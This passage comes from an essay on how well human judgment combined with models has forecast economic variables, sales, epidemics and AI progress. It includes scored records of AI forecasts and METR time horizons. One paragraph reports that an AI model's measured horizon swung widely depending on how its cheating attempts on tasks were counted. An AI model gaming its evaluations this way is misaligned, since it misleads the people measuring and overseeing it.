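However, the raw Blue Chip forecasts were about as accurate as the hybrid for the current quarter and the next three, even though Wright gave the survey a slight disadvantage in timing. The survey forecasts were better for growth in the current quarter and worse for interest rates three quarters ahead. So at short horizons the judgments improved the model but gained little from it. The model was mainly useful for forecasting variables and dates the survey leaves out, and for working through hypothetical policies.

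Wright also acknowledged a form of double counting, because the survey respondents had already seen much of the data he used to revise the prior. This breaks the rules of Bayesian inference. He defended the method by pointing to its accuracy. That defence is reasonable when a hundred quarters of forecasts can be checked against outcomes, but someone forecasting the arrival of TAI can't use it.

Tallman and Zaman reached similar results by reweighting simulated futures instead of changing the prior. They first matched a VAR to a survey's estimate of the current quarter, then measured how much adding the survey's long-run forecasts improved accuracy between 1994 and 2016. The mean squared error fell by 23% for growth six quarters ahead and by about 40% for consumer price inflation three years ahead. Because these errors are squared, the reductions correspond to 12% and 23% on Wright's measure.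 The error for the central bank's interest rate fell substantially, while unemployment forecasts barely changed. Employment and wage forecasts improved too, although Tallman and Zaman had not matched them to a survey.

The gains were larger for models fitted to data from 1959 than for models fitted to data from 1985, which had fewer outdated data to correct for. Growth forecasts improved mainly during the 2008 recession and the slow recovery, when professional forecasters lowered their long-run expectations while the VAR kept predicting a return to older growth rates. A survey may therefore add little for many years and then help a great deal after a lasting change.

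Tallman and Zaman also had to decide how many quarters ahead a forecast should reach the long-run survey value. They used about $1/(1-\rho)$ quarters, with a minimum of five, where $\rho$ is the share of a deviation that remains after each quarter. This gives five quarters for $\rho = 0.8$ and 20 for $\rho = 0.95$. They used five quarters for growth and 22 to 26 for unemployment.

### A better estimate of the present

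Governments publish economic statistics with a delay, so forecasters have to estimate even the current quarter, which economists call nowcasting. Judgment can help because people see strikes, bank failures and monthly reports before a quarterly model's data reflect them.

Jon Faust and Jonathan Wright tested how much knowledge of the present accounts for the accuracy of the Greenbook, the forecast that staff at the US Federal Reserve prepare for its policymakers. In *Comparing Greenbook and Reduced Form Forecasts Using a Large Realtime Dataset* (2009), they started simple statistical models from the staff's nowcast, an estimate of current conditions. The Greenbook then had little advantage in forecasting economic growth over a model that used only past growth, though it remained more accurate for inflation. The staff's judgment about growth was thus valuable mostly because they knew more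 about the present. In later work on inflation, Faust and Wright started a range of models from the current-quarter forecasts in the Survey of Professional Forecasters.

Krueger and colleagues compared judgmental nowcasts from the same survey with nowcasts from small models that use monthly data. They reweighted a quarterly VAR's forecasts to match each one, for the years 1988 to 2013. The root-mean-square error fell by these amounts (a minus sign means that it rose):

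| Forecast and source of nowcast | Current quarter | 1 quarter later | 2 later | 3 later | 4 later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growth, survey | 34% | 5% | 5% | −1% | −1% |
| Growth, monthly model | 21% | 4% | 3% | −1% | −1% |
| Unemployment, survey | 36% | 24% | 18% | 13% | 10% |
| Unemployment, monthly model | 60% | 45% | 34% | 23% | 16% |

The benefit lasts longer for unemployment because unemployment changes slowly. In the VAR's forecasts at the end of 2008, the correlation between one quarter and the next was 0.76 for unemployment and only 0.20 for growth. Over the full period, though, the reductions for unemployment beyond the current quarter were not statistically significant.

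The comparison between nowcasts is more informative about judgment. The monthly models beat the survey for unemployment and interest rates, so the quarterly VAR's weakness there was more a lack of recent data than a lack of human judgment. The survey was better for growth, mainly because respondents recognised the severity of the 2008 recession sooner. Before the recession, the two were almost equally accurate on growth. Modellers who can add the latest data to a model should do so before asking a panel for the same information.

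### Survey averages and survey ranges

People can forecast the central value well but misjudge the range around it. Bańbura, Brenna and colleagues tested this for euro area growth and inflation between 2001 and 2019 in *Combining Bayesian VAR and survey density forecasts* (2022). They pooled 12 VARs and one simpler model, with weights based on past accuracy, and used the European Central Bank's survey of professional forecasters in several ways. They scored the results with the continuous ranked probability score, which extends the Brier score from yes-or-no questions to a whole distribution.

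Adjusting each model to match the survey's average forecast before pooling worked best overall. Compared with pooling the models alone, this improved the score by about 7–8% for inflation one and two years ahead and for growth one year ahead, but worsened it by 8% for growth two years ahead.

Also matching the survey's spread gave worse results in all four cases, because the respondents were overconfident. Under the logarithmic score, matching the spread made the forecasts worse than the models alone, though only slightly for inflation one year ahead. Including the survey in the pool as another forecast changed little, because its weight was never very large.

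The questionnaire caused part of the problem. In early 2009, respondents divided their probability among ranges of growth, the lowest of which covered everything below −1.1%. They put a lot of probability in that range but had no way to show how far below −1.1% they expected growth to fall. Growth in the year to the third quarter was close to −5%. The organisers later added ten more ranges.

The pandemic reversed the result for spreads. In the first week of April 2020, when the survey's respondents forecast growth for late 2020, they knew about the lockdowns, but the models' data barely reflected them. Once the data included the extreme figures, the models' ranges for growth in 2021 ran from about −40 to +40 percentage points. Using the survey's narrower ranges then improved the forecasts. Bańbura and colleagues note that they had not modified the models to handle such extreme data, and that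 doing so might reduce the survey's advantage.

Other studies of the euro area support using professional forecasts but suggest that the gains will be modest. Ganics and Odendahl (2019), in *Bayesian VAR Forecasts, Survey Information and Structural Change in the Euro Area*, matched a VAR's paths to survey forecasts one and two years ahead and significantly improved both its central forecasts and its distributions. Bańbura, Leiva-Leon and Menz (2021), in *Do inflation expectations improve model-based inflation forecasts?*, tested many models and found that including expectations typically brought gains that were not large, though they were statistically significant in some periods. In a summary of their work, they report that professional forecasters' expectations helped, while those of households and firms generally did not.

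### Judgment that covers up a weak model

In all these studies, researchers combined the two sources by a fixed rule. Central banks often work less formally, with staff and policymakers changing a model's results until they find them plausible. Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the Federal Reserve, examined this practice in *Forecasting for monetary policy making and communication at the Bank of England* (2024), a review the Bank commissioned after inflation rose far above its forecasts. He found that the Bank's forecasts had recently worsened about as much as those of other central banks. But he also found that its main model had serious shortcomings, which staff worked around with makeshift fixes and extensive judgment. He recommended that the Bank replace the model or thoroughly revise it.

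A judgmental adjustment can correct a model's forecast without correcting the model, which may then be wrong when used for other questions. Suppose a model's inflation forecasts are 1 percentage point too low because it understates how much wages affect prices. Staff can add 1 point every quarter and publish accurate forecasts. But if they use the model to estimate how faster wage growth would affect inflation, the estimate will still be too low. Repeated adjustments also make it harder to learn from errors, because it is hard to tell whether the model or the adjustment was wrong.

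Similarly, moving an AI progress model's arrival date by two years may make the date more accurate, but it won't correct the model's estimate of how much a cap on training compute would delay arrival. If forecasters make the same adjustment in every update, they should try to add its cause to the model's equations.

### Manual adjustments to sales forecasts

Companies provide the largest body of evidence on informal adjustments. A typical supply-chain company starts with a forecast from a simple statistical method that uses only past sales, according to *Producing more efficient demand forecasts* (Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues, 2006). Demand planners then adjust it for exceptional events such as a promotion or a new customer. In *Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments* (2009), the same researchers compared more than 60,000 forecasts from four companies with actual sales. Adjustments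 improved average accuracy in three of the four companies.

The effect of adjustments varied widely around the average. Larger adjustments tended to improve accuracy more, while smaller ones often reduced it. Upward adjustments were much less likely to improve accuracy than downward ones and were more often in the wrong direction, which Fildes and colleagues interpreted as a general bias towards optimism.

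A little algebra shows when an adjustment helps. Let $e$ be actual sales minus the system's forecast, and $a$ the planner's adjustment. The squared error changes from $e^2$ to $(e-a)^2$, so the improvement is

$$e^2 - (e-a)^2 = a\,(2e - a)$$

An adjustment improves a forecast if it goes in the right direction and is less than twice as large as it should be. If a company's forecasting system forecasts sales of 100 units and the company sells 130, any increase of less than 60 helps.

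Now consider many adjustments of size $a$. If sales differ from the system's forecast by $ka$ on average, in the direction of the adjustment, the average improvement is

$$a^2\,(2k - 1)$$

Adjusting a forecast helps only if $k$, the justified share of the typical adjustment, is above one half. Planners who make a large change usually have a specific reason, such as a signed contract, so $k$ is probably high. Small changes are more often reactions to random movements in last month's sales, and for those reactions $k$ is close to zero. Optimism lowers $k$ for upward adjustments.

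If planners add 20 units to certain forecasts and sales then exceed the system's forecasts by 8 on average, $k$ is 0.4 and the adjustments raise the mean squared error by 80. Adding only 8 units would lower it by 64. A company with a record of past adjustments can estimate $k$ separately for increases and decreases, then multiply each new adjustment by the matching $k$. Without such a record, it can average the system's forecast with the planner's, as Robert Blattberg and Stephen Hoch proposed in *Database Models and Managerial Intuition* (1990). Averaging halves every adjustment, and the halved adjustments lower the mean squared error if $k$ is above one quarter.

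The formula also shows that a small adjustment can do only limited damage. Changing a forecast by 5 units when $k$ is 0 raises the mean squared error by 25, whereas changing it by 50 units when $k$ is 0.9 lowers the error by 2,000. Making many small changes is still a bad habit, because it takes planners' time away from the few products for which they have information the system lacks.

### Promotions that the system already includes

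Even a large adjustment made for a good reason will make a forecast less accurate if the forecast already accounts for that reason. In *Use of contextual and model-based information in adjusting promotional forecasts* (2023), Anna Sroginis, Robert Fildes and Nikolaos Kourentzes examined how a British retailer makes its forecasts, then ran experiments in which participants saw past sales, a statistical forecast and written information about promotions. Some of the statistical forecasts covered only ordinary sales, and others already included the effect of the promotion. When the forecast included that effect, participants tended to misinterpret the written information and adjust too much, which reduced accuracy.

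Suppose a shop normally sells 1,000 units a week and a promotion adds 300. A system that accounts for promotions will forecast 1,300. If a planner then reads about the promotion and adds another 300, the forecast becomes 1,600. The planner is right about the promotion and the size of its effect, but $k$ is zero because the system's forecast needed no correction.

Telling people the size of a typical effect does not fully solve the problem. In *Use and misuse of information in supply chain forecasting of promotion effects* (2019), Fildes, Goodwin and Dilek Önkal gave forecasters the average sales increase from past promotions, but other information, including details with no predictive value, still distracted them from it. A system could instead display "1,000 ordinary sales plus 300 from the promotion", and planners could change only the part they disagree with. A model of AI progress could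 similarly list the projected growth from more compute, from better algorithms and from AI's help with research.

### A crowd's reproduction number

In epidemic forecasting, researchers have tested a hybrid in which a crowd supplies a model's most important input. The effective reproduction number, $R$, is the average number of people each infected person infects. If one round of infection takes $g$ days and $R$ stays constant, cases after $d$ days have grown by a factor of about

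$$R^{\,d/g}$$

If each round of infection takes five days, an $R$ of 1.1 multiplies cases by 1.7 in four weeks, and an $R$ of 1.3 multiplies them by 4.3. After one week, the factors are only 1.14 and 1.44. People may be able to judge whether a school holiday or a new variant will raise $R$, so the hybrid uses their judgment for $R$ and a model to calculate the resulting cases.

Nikos Bosse and colleagues first tested crowds and models separately. *Comparing human and model-based forecasts of COVID-19 in Germany and Poland* (2022) evaluated a crowd of researchers and volunteers against an ensemble, which combined forecasts from many research groups' models. Both predicted cases and deaths one to four weeks ahead during the winter of 2020–21. Two weeks ahead, the crowd's error score was 11% lower than the ensemble's for cases but 26% higher for deaths. The crowd did better on cases at every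 horizon, despite being overconfident.

The difference between cases and deaths makes sense because future cases depend on policy and behaviour, which people can anticipate from the news. Deaths follow cases after a fairly regular delay, so a model can estimate many of the next few weeks' deaths from infections that have already happened.

*Human judgement forecasting of COVID-19 in the UK* (2023) tested a hybrid of human judgment and modelling over 13 weeks in the summer of 2021. Participants could forecast cases and deaths directly or forecast $R$, which a simulation then converted into cases and deaths. The $R$-based forecasts were about as accurate as the direct ones for cases but less accurate for deaths. All the human forecasts together performed about as well as the European ensemble of models, although the ranking depended on details of the scoring.

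The hybrid had no clear advantage over asking people for the answer directly. One possible reason is that it also passes on the simulation's errors, such as a wrong assumption about what share of infected people die. The trial covered only one country and one summer, so it is weak evidence against the method, but it shows that dividing the work sensibly between people and a model does not guarantee a better forecast. Elicited growth rates for AI spending and algorithms pass through a model in the same way, and nobody has yet compared the results with direct forecasts on enough resolved questions to tell which are more accurate.

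### World events

The US intelligence community's research agency, IARPA, ran the Hybrid Forecasting Competition to test combinations of people and machines on questions about politics, economics and disease. *Hybrid forecasting of geopolitical events* (Benjamin, Morstatter and colleagues, 2023) reports the results of one team's system, SAGE, which showed people statistical forecasts and then combined their answers with the machine forecasts. SAGE weighted forecasts by the forecaster's assessed skill and by how recent the forecast was, and corrected for overconfidence. In an eight-month test, 1,085 people answered 398 questions.

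In a test covering many different questions, the hybrid was more accurate than a comparison system that used only human forecasts. Skilled forecasters who saw machine forecasts also did better than those who saw only historical data. These results are encouraging because of the range of questions and the direct comparison with people working without the hybrid. The machine forecasts also let the hybrid maintain its accuracy with fewer human answers per question, which matters to an organisation with hundreds of questions and few good forecasters.

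SAGE used the machine forecasts both to inform people and to calculate the final answer. This risks counting the same information twice, but the gain in accuracy suggests that it did no serious harm on these questions. Statistical forecasts work best for questions with a long record, such as an exchange rate, which the first use of an AI system to replace a company's engineers does not have.

### How far the results carry over to AI

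Among the uses of judgment in AI forecasting, these tests best support adjusting a quantitative model for recent events that its data do not yet reflect. Public measurements of AI lag behind the systems developers use internally, and METR considers its time-horizon estimates unreliable above 16 hours. Someone with good information about unreleased systems could therefore improve the model's starting point, much as professional forecasters did for economic growth in 2008.

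For AI, such a correction might last longer. The benefit of knowing this quarter's economic growth fades within a year because growth soon returns to its average, whereas a time horizon keeps growing from whatever level it has reached. If the true horizon is twice the measured one and doubles every 131 days, every later milestone on the trend arrives 131 days sooner. This shift matters a lot for a forecast of next year and much less for one of 2040, where uncertainty about the growth rate is far larger.

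The evidence for long-run survey anchors is harder to apply to AI. Inflation tends to return to a level that the central bank influences, and professional forecasters know the bank's aims. AI capability has no such level. A panel could supply a long-run growth rate instead, but this would help only if its members recognised a lasting change in the trend sooner than a model does. Economists did this for inflation over 25 years, but that period contains only about 12 separate two-year intervals, and METR's record since 2019 contains three or four.

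Professional economists were also overconfident despite getting new results every quarter, so a modeller shouldn't assume that an AI panel's ranges are wide enough. In ordinary times, it would be safer to match the model to the panel's central forecast but keep the model's wider spread. After a sudden change that makes the model's range absurd, the panel's range may be more useful.

The sales evidence suggests ignoring very small adjustments, such as Kokotajlo's one-month change to the AI Futures Model's date, and paying more attention to large ones with a stated cause. But sales planners have seen many promotions and can learn how much each one adds. Forecasters who adjust for AI's future help with hardware research have never seen the full effect, so even a well-reasoned large adjustment could be far too large. They could record their adjustments to near-term forecasts and estimate $k$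 from the results, though accuracy on next quarter's benchmarks might not carry over to a milestone ten years away.

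## How judgment and models have done on AI so far

AI forecasters have a much shorter record than economists or sales planners. They have mostly underestimated both the inputs to AI progress and its near-term results. Simple trend lines have usually been at least as accurate as human judgment, and nobody has yet shown that combining the two beats using the better one alone.

### Forecasts of the inputs

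In 2023 Hadshar checked the XPT superforecasters' and Cotra's input forecasts against Epoch AI's estimates:

| Input | XPT superforecasters | Cotra | Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of the largest training run | 35 million dollars (2024) | 1 billion dollars (2025) | about 60 million (starting value in its 2023 model) |
| FLOP per dollar | 7 × 10¹⁷ (2024) | 3.8 × 10¹⁸ (2025) | already above both by 2023 |
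| Halving time of the compute required | 1.6 years | 2–3.5 years | 0.75 years |

The superforecasters' forecast of training costs was proved wrong more than a year before its target date. Cotra's was more than ten times Epoch AI's 2023 estimate, although by 2022 she had become less confident that a training run would cost a billion dollars by 2025. Hadshar judged that both chip-price forecasts had already failed, which could happen so early only if compute was already cheaper than either Cotra or the superforecasters expected. Cotra's price forecast was closer. Both also underestimated how quickly algorithms would improve, though the superforecasters were closer on this.

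The superforecasters erred more seriously on the growth rate than on the starting cost. At the 146–246% annual growth that Epoch AI adopted in October 2023, the cost of a training run rises from $60 million to $1 billion in about two to three years. At the 8.6% implied by the superforecasters' medians, the same increase takes 34 years.

Even the faster rate may be wrong for single training runs. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) give their best guess that no leading company had done a training run substantially larger than that of GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025. They are very unsure, because companies disclose so little. If they are right, the largest run hardly grew for a year while companies' total spending on compute kept rising three- to fourfold annually. In that case, a modeller should ask forecasters about total research compute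 as well as the largest run.

Errors in different inputs can also cancel out. Over five years, a halving time of 0.75 years adds 2 OOMs of efficiency, while Cotra's halving time of 2 to 3.5 years adds only 0.4 to 0.75. If the largest run of 2025 cost 300 million dollars instead of her 1 billion, her spending figure was 0.5 OOMs too high, which would offset a third or more of the efficiency shortfall. A model's total can therefore be more accurate than its inputs, so forecasters should score each input separately.

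One early forecast of an input did hold up. In 2021 Daniel Kokotajlo predicted that the largest training run of 2024 would use around 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, lists this among Kokotajlo's successes and attributes such successes largely to taking straight lines on logarithmic graphs seriously even when the results sound like science fiction.

New inputs have moved the older models' dates earlier. Cotra updated her model in August 2022 and moved her median for TAI from 2050 to 2040. Epoch AI's 2023 revisions moved the Direct Approach's date from 2036 to 2029. The superforecasters' inputs imply that effective compute grows by about 0.3 OOMs a year, whereas Kwa's model assumed 1.1 for January 2026. A requirement 6 OOMs away would take 20 years to reach at the first rate and about five and a half at the second. These comparisons show how much the inputs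 matter, but they do not test whether the models' compute requirements are right.

### Forecasts of near-term capabilities

By 2025, 38 of the XPT's 172 questions had known answers. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* (2025), the organisers report how much probability each group had given to the AI results that actually occurred:

| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
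|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Multiplying the probabilities in each column suggests that the experts considered the four results together about 65 times as likely as the superforecasters did. That would be strong evidence for the experts if the results were independent, but all four depend on the same improvement in language models. If they count as a single surprise, the ratio is closer to 3, the geometric mean of the four separate ratios.

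The same forecasters were too optimistic about climate technology, so they weren't pessimistic about technology in general. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024 and experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Over all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate.

People who follow AI closely did better over a single year. Epoch AI, the AI Futures Project and AI Digest reviewed a survey in which 421 people forecast the state of AI at the end of 2025. Most worked or studied in AI, and half expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030.

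| Measure | At the start | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (computer security) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Yearly revenue rate of three AI companies | 4.7 billion dollars | 16 billion | 30.4 billion |
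| Americans naming technology as the top national problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% |

The benchmark forecasts were good, with two nearly exact and one too high. The revenue forecast was far too low, partly because the survey gave an outdated starting figure instead of the correct one, about 6.4 billion dollars. Many respondents seem to have expected revenue to double or triple, which would have given at most 19 billion dollars from the correct start, but it grew 4.8-fold.

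The survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise its ratings of several risks. The median probabilities were 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for model autonomy and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Epoch AI counted all three increases as having happened. The average Brier score for these medians is 0.26, about the same as for answering 50% each time.

Forecasts made later in 2025 fell behind faster. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored 18 months of forecasts, including his own as a member of LEAP. He had forecast a FrontierMath score of 32% for the end of 2026, higher than most forecasters did. The best score reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. On LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming, he forecast 23% for the end of 2026, but AI reached 53% a year before then.

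The largest forecasting errors were in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of over 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast for when AI would solve an unsolved problem such as a Millennium Prize problem was about 2054. Todd writes that AI seems to have solved a Millennium Prize problem in September 2026, although formal validation could take several years. He had given this a 7% chance of happening by the end of 2027.

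According to Todd, superforecasters and the public underestimated AI progress the most, AI experts did better, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Events that leaders expected within six months tended to take six to 18 months. Todd and most other forecasters correctly expected that AI would not yet have large effects on employment or economic output.

He gives two reasons for his own errors. He had placed his forecasts between the long-run trend and the faster trend since 2024, and progress followed the faster one. He had also thought about low benchmark scores in terms of percentage points rather than growth rates. If a score rises from 2% to 4% in a year and keeps doubling, it reaches 32% after three more years, but someone who adds 2 points a year would expect 10%.

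### A year-end forecast overtaken in May

LEAP's forecasts of METR's 80% time horizon can be compared directly with a trend. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened in April 2026. The median forecast for the end of the year was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR published a measurement of 3 hours 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, according to the Forecasting Research Institute.

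Extrapolating from 1.5 hours at METR's long-run doubling time of 196 days gives 3.7 hours at the end of the year, and the post-2023 doubling time of 131 days gives 5.8 hours. These results are approximate because the doubling times describe the 50% horizon, but even the slower trend gives a result above all three medians. Todd had forecast 6 hours and still considered that on track in October.

Later measurements are less useful for checking forecasts. In June, METR (2026) tested Anthropic's Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper limit to the model's abilities, though the results were consistent with progress roughly on trend. The same month, METR (2026) found that the measured horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how attempts that involved cheating were counted. According to a July 2026 report in eWeek, METR estimated 11.3 hours if those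 attempts counted as failures and more than 270 hours if they counted as successes.

That range is too wide to identify the right trend. Claude Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes in November 2025. Seven months later, a doubling time of 196 days would give a horizon of about 10 hours, 131 days about 15, and 89 days about 25. The lower estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol is close to the 10-hour projection, while the higher one is far above all three. Organisers who ask forecasters about time horizons now need to state how they will count cheating and which version of METR's tasks they will use.

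Cotra's January forecast of 24 hours for the end of 2026 has the same difficulty. By March she guessed that the true figure would exceed 100 hours, but she doubted that METR could build enough long tasks to measure it. The February estimate of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 already had a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR's suite then had only 19 software tasks estimated to take people more than eight hours, and the model had solved 14 of them at least once.

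Cotra also made ten forecasts about specific achievements and scored them in August on her blog, Planned Obsolescence (2026). In each of five areas, she had chosen an easier task that she gave about an 80% chance of being achieved by the end of 2026 and a harder one that she gave about 20%. By mid-August, AI had finished a Pokémon game and got full marks at the Mathematical Olympiad, and it could probably make a simple visual novel. Of the harder tasks, it had arguably produced mathematics good enough for a top journal, although it might not have been able to write the paper. It was nowhere near able to organise a wedding for 100 guests.

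She concluded that milestones were arriving 30–50% faster than she had predicted, but her probabilities may still turn out to be well calibrated. They imply that AI would do four of the easier tasks and one of the harder ones by the end of December. By August, it had done about three of the easier tasks and perhaps one of the harder ones.

### How trend lines and a detailed scenario have done

Extrapolating METR's trend has worked well as a general method, but the result depends on the years used. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) estimated in August that horizons had been doubling about every 135 days that year, compared with 185 days in 2024 and 210 historically. The historical rate implies 3.3-fold growth in a year, while the 2025 rate implies 6.5-fold. Both are simple extrapolations of the same data, so choosing between them takes judgment.

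The fastest recent trend may not be the safest choice either. *METR Time Horizons* (2026) estimates recent growth at about tenfold a year but forecasts a slowdown in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning accounts for a sizeable share of compute spending and developers can no longer expand it as quickly.

*AI 2027* made dozens of predictions, which its authors have since graded. They divide actual progress by predicted progress, so 100% means progress is on schedule. In February 2026 Lifland and Kokotajlo put the overall pace at roughly 65%. They raised this to about 75% in July, and Todd cites their later range of 70–90%.

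Revenue was slightly ahead of schedule at the end of 2025, with OpenAI at an annual rate of about 20 billion dollars compared with a predicted 18 billion. By September 2026 Anthropic's was around 65 billion, well above the scenario's 38 billion for the largest AI company. Progress on SWE-bench Verified was behind schedule, with a best score of 74.5% in mid-2025, compared with a predicted rise from 72% to 85%.

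The overall grade depends on the averaging method. In February, averaging by category gave 58–66%, while treating each prediction separately gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. If the scenario placed a milestone two years after publication, a pace of 58% implies it would take 41 months, and a pace of 84% implies 29. The grade for time horizons depends on the baseline. Progress was at 104% of the pace in a central run of the authors' model, but 66% of the pace in their published curve, which contained an error.

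AI's contribution to research is even harder to grade, because nobody measures it directly. The February grading put it behind schedule, mainly because it used a lower estimate than before of how much AI was helping in early 2025. In November, Lifland and colleagues concluded from METR's new estimate for Anthropic that AI-driven acceleration was five months ahead of the scenario. AI improved between the two gradings, but much of the change in grade could come from the change of source.

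*AI 2027* described the sequence of events its authors thought most likely, but their median dates were later. A pace below 100% therefore does not show that their median forecasts were too early. As Todd argues, the scenario was still one of the most accurate forecasts of its period, since most others predicted much slower progress than occurred.

### How much these records can prove

Nearly all these forecasts cover one period of rapid growth. Someone who predicted twice the usual rate of progress whatever the evidence would have a very good record from 2024 to 2026. Only a period of slower progress would distinguish that person from a skilled forecaster. If growth in time horizons falls back, as *METR Time Horizons* predicts, that will be the first serious test of the boldest forecasters.

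Several of the records are also self-graded. Cotra, Todd and *AI 2027* all reported their own mistakes, and Cotra had AI models help judge her results. But each decided how to treat ambiguous cases, and forecasters with bad records have less reason to publish a review. In a fairer comparison, outsiders would collect every dated forecast from a fixed group and score them by rules written in advance.

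Forecasters who are accurate about AI capabilities may not be as accurate about other subjects. Nardo found that Kokotajlo's technical forecasts from 2021 mostly held up, while his political, geopolitical and cultural ones mostly did not. Event trees depend on forecasts of laws, wars and markets, and the people with the best records on AI benchmarks may not be the right people to make those forecasts.

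Forecasters' near-term accuracy has also had little relation to their long-range views. In the XPT, it had almost no correlation with their forecasts of catastrophe by 2100. In the AI Digest survey, people who expected human-level machines by 2030 were about as accurate as those who expected them later.

The next XPT questions resolve in 2030. Superforecasters gave a 1% chance that Nick Bostrom would affirm by then that AGI exists, and experts gave 9%. If he does, the result will favour the experts by a factor of nine. If he doesn't, it will favour the superforecasters by a factor of only 0.99/0.91, or about 1.09. One more year of slow progress would therefore be weak evidence about which group is more accurate, even though they disagree a great deal about AI.

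### Whether a combination has beaten its parts

The XPT gives the clearest comparison between people and a simple model. Individual forecasters did not beat an algorithm that extrapolated the current trend, or even one that assumed no change. Taking the median of their forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. There was weak evidence that the median beat the no-change forecast, but no evidence that it beat the trend forecast. The Forecasting Research Institute notes that many of the questions concerned unlikely events or slow-moving quantities, which suit simple algorithms. A no-change forecast would have done very badly on the AI questions.

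The median is a combination of judgments, so this result doesn't show whether adding judgment to a trend helps. The evidence from individual cases is mixed. Cotra raised the trend's 20 hours to 24, which was probably in the right direction but far too small a change. Todd's compromise between two trends was less accurate than the faster trend alone. Both forecasters gave too much weight to the slower long-run rate.

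A more formal combination will be tested soon. After METR published its estimate for Anthropic, Lifland and colleagues kept only the simulated futures from the AI Futures Model in which AI was speeding up progress 1.7-fold in November 2026. This is an extreme form of reweighting, since fewer than 4% of the runs with Kokotajlo's settings had reached that speed-up. The remaining runs gave a median of February 2027 for a Superhuman AI Researcher. The date moved later when they also required a 1.2-fold speed-up in May, because that implied slower growth. A simple extrapolation of AI's research taste gave July or September 2027.

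The filtered runs are only as reliable as the estimate used to select them. In *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) argues that more compute for experiments is a likely cause of Anthropic's acceleration. If so, AI caused less of the acceleration than METR guessed, and the filter has kept the wrong runs. He adds that METR's findings concern the automation of AI research and provide no evidence about how quickly that research would lead to AI that surpasses experts in every field. The filter therefore can't correct the model's account of that later step.

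Even if the filtered model turns out to be right, one milestone would be weak evidence. Suppose a combination improves the Brier score by an average of 0.01 per question over the better of its two parts, and the difference has a standard deviation of 0.1. Researchers would need about 400 independent questions before the average improvement was twice its standard error. But questions about AI are not independent. If each pair of differences had a correlation of only 0.05, then by the formula for dependent sources, any number of questions would give less information than 20 independent ones. A good test therefore has to cover several years and several parts of AI progress, with the trend, the panel's forecast and the combination all recorded in advance.

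### AI systems as forecasters

AI systems could make such tests much cheaper. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that a team of ten professional forecasters from Metaculus beat a team of the ten best AI systems by an average of 0.26 points per question, far too little to be statistically significant. The gap had been about 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual AI system.

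Other comparisons have had similar results. In July the Forecasting Research Institute announced that AI systems had probably matched skilled human forecasters on its test, ForecastBench (de Neufville, 2026, *Tetlock Among the Machines*). De Neufville, a forecaster who works with an AI forecasting company, had written a year earlier that the best language models could not compete.

Alexander (2026) points out in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that hiring superforecasters costs thousands of dollars and takes weeks, while an AI system can answer many related questions at little cost. This would especially help with event trees. A modeller who wants the chance of a new restriction from each of three governments, in each of eight years, at each of five levels of AI ability needs 120 conditional probabilities. Few human panels would answer them all. Ten yes-or-no events produce 1,024 branches, which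 is impractical for people but feasible with AI at a higher cost.

The answers may not be accurate. According to Alexander, the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems about a year earlier and found them significantly worse at conditional questions than at ordinary ones. Experts he spoke to expected gradual improvement but thought AI systems were still worse at conditional questions than the best superforecasters. The institute is preparing a new benchmark.

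Causal questions are harder still to check, because nobody can rerun history without a particular law. The institute plans to use *Freeciv*, a strategy game in which researchers can reload a saved position, change one thing and compare the outcomes. This would show whether an AI system can tell a cause from a correlation in the game, but not whether the skill carries over to questions about chip shortages or export controls.

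Forecasters also have trouble predicting AI progress itself. Earlier in the summer of 2026, top human and AI forecasters gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem that year. AI forecasters that share the usual tendency to underestimate AI progress would not correct it in a human panel, however many questions they answered.

Adding more AI forecasters to a team does not necessarily improve its forecasts. In Metaculus's comparison, the team of all 274 AI systems trailed the professionals by 12 points, while the team of the best ten trailed by 0.26. AI systems can draw on the same published trends and models as people, so a modeller who adds AI forecasts to a compute-based model may count METR's data more than once.

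No published test has compared an AI system's direct forecasts with those of a compute-based model that uses the same system's conditional forecasts as inputs. Researchers could begin with questions that resolve within a few months, such as benchmark scores after a new release or data-centre capacity after a change in export rules. They would have to use new questions, because an AI system may have learned the answers to old ones in training.
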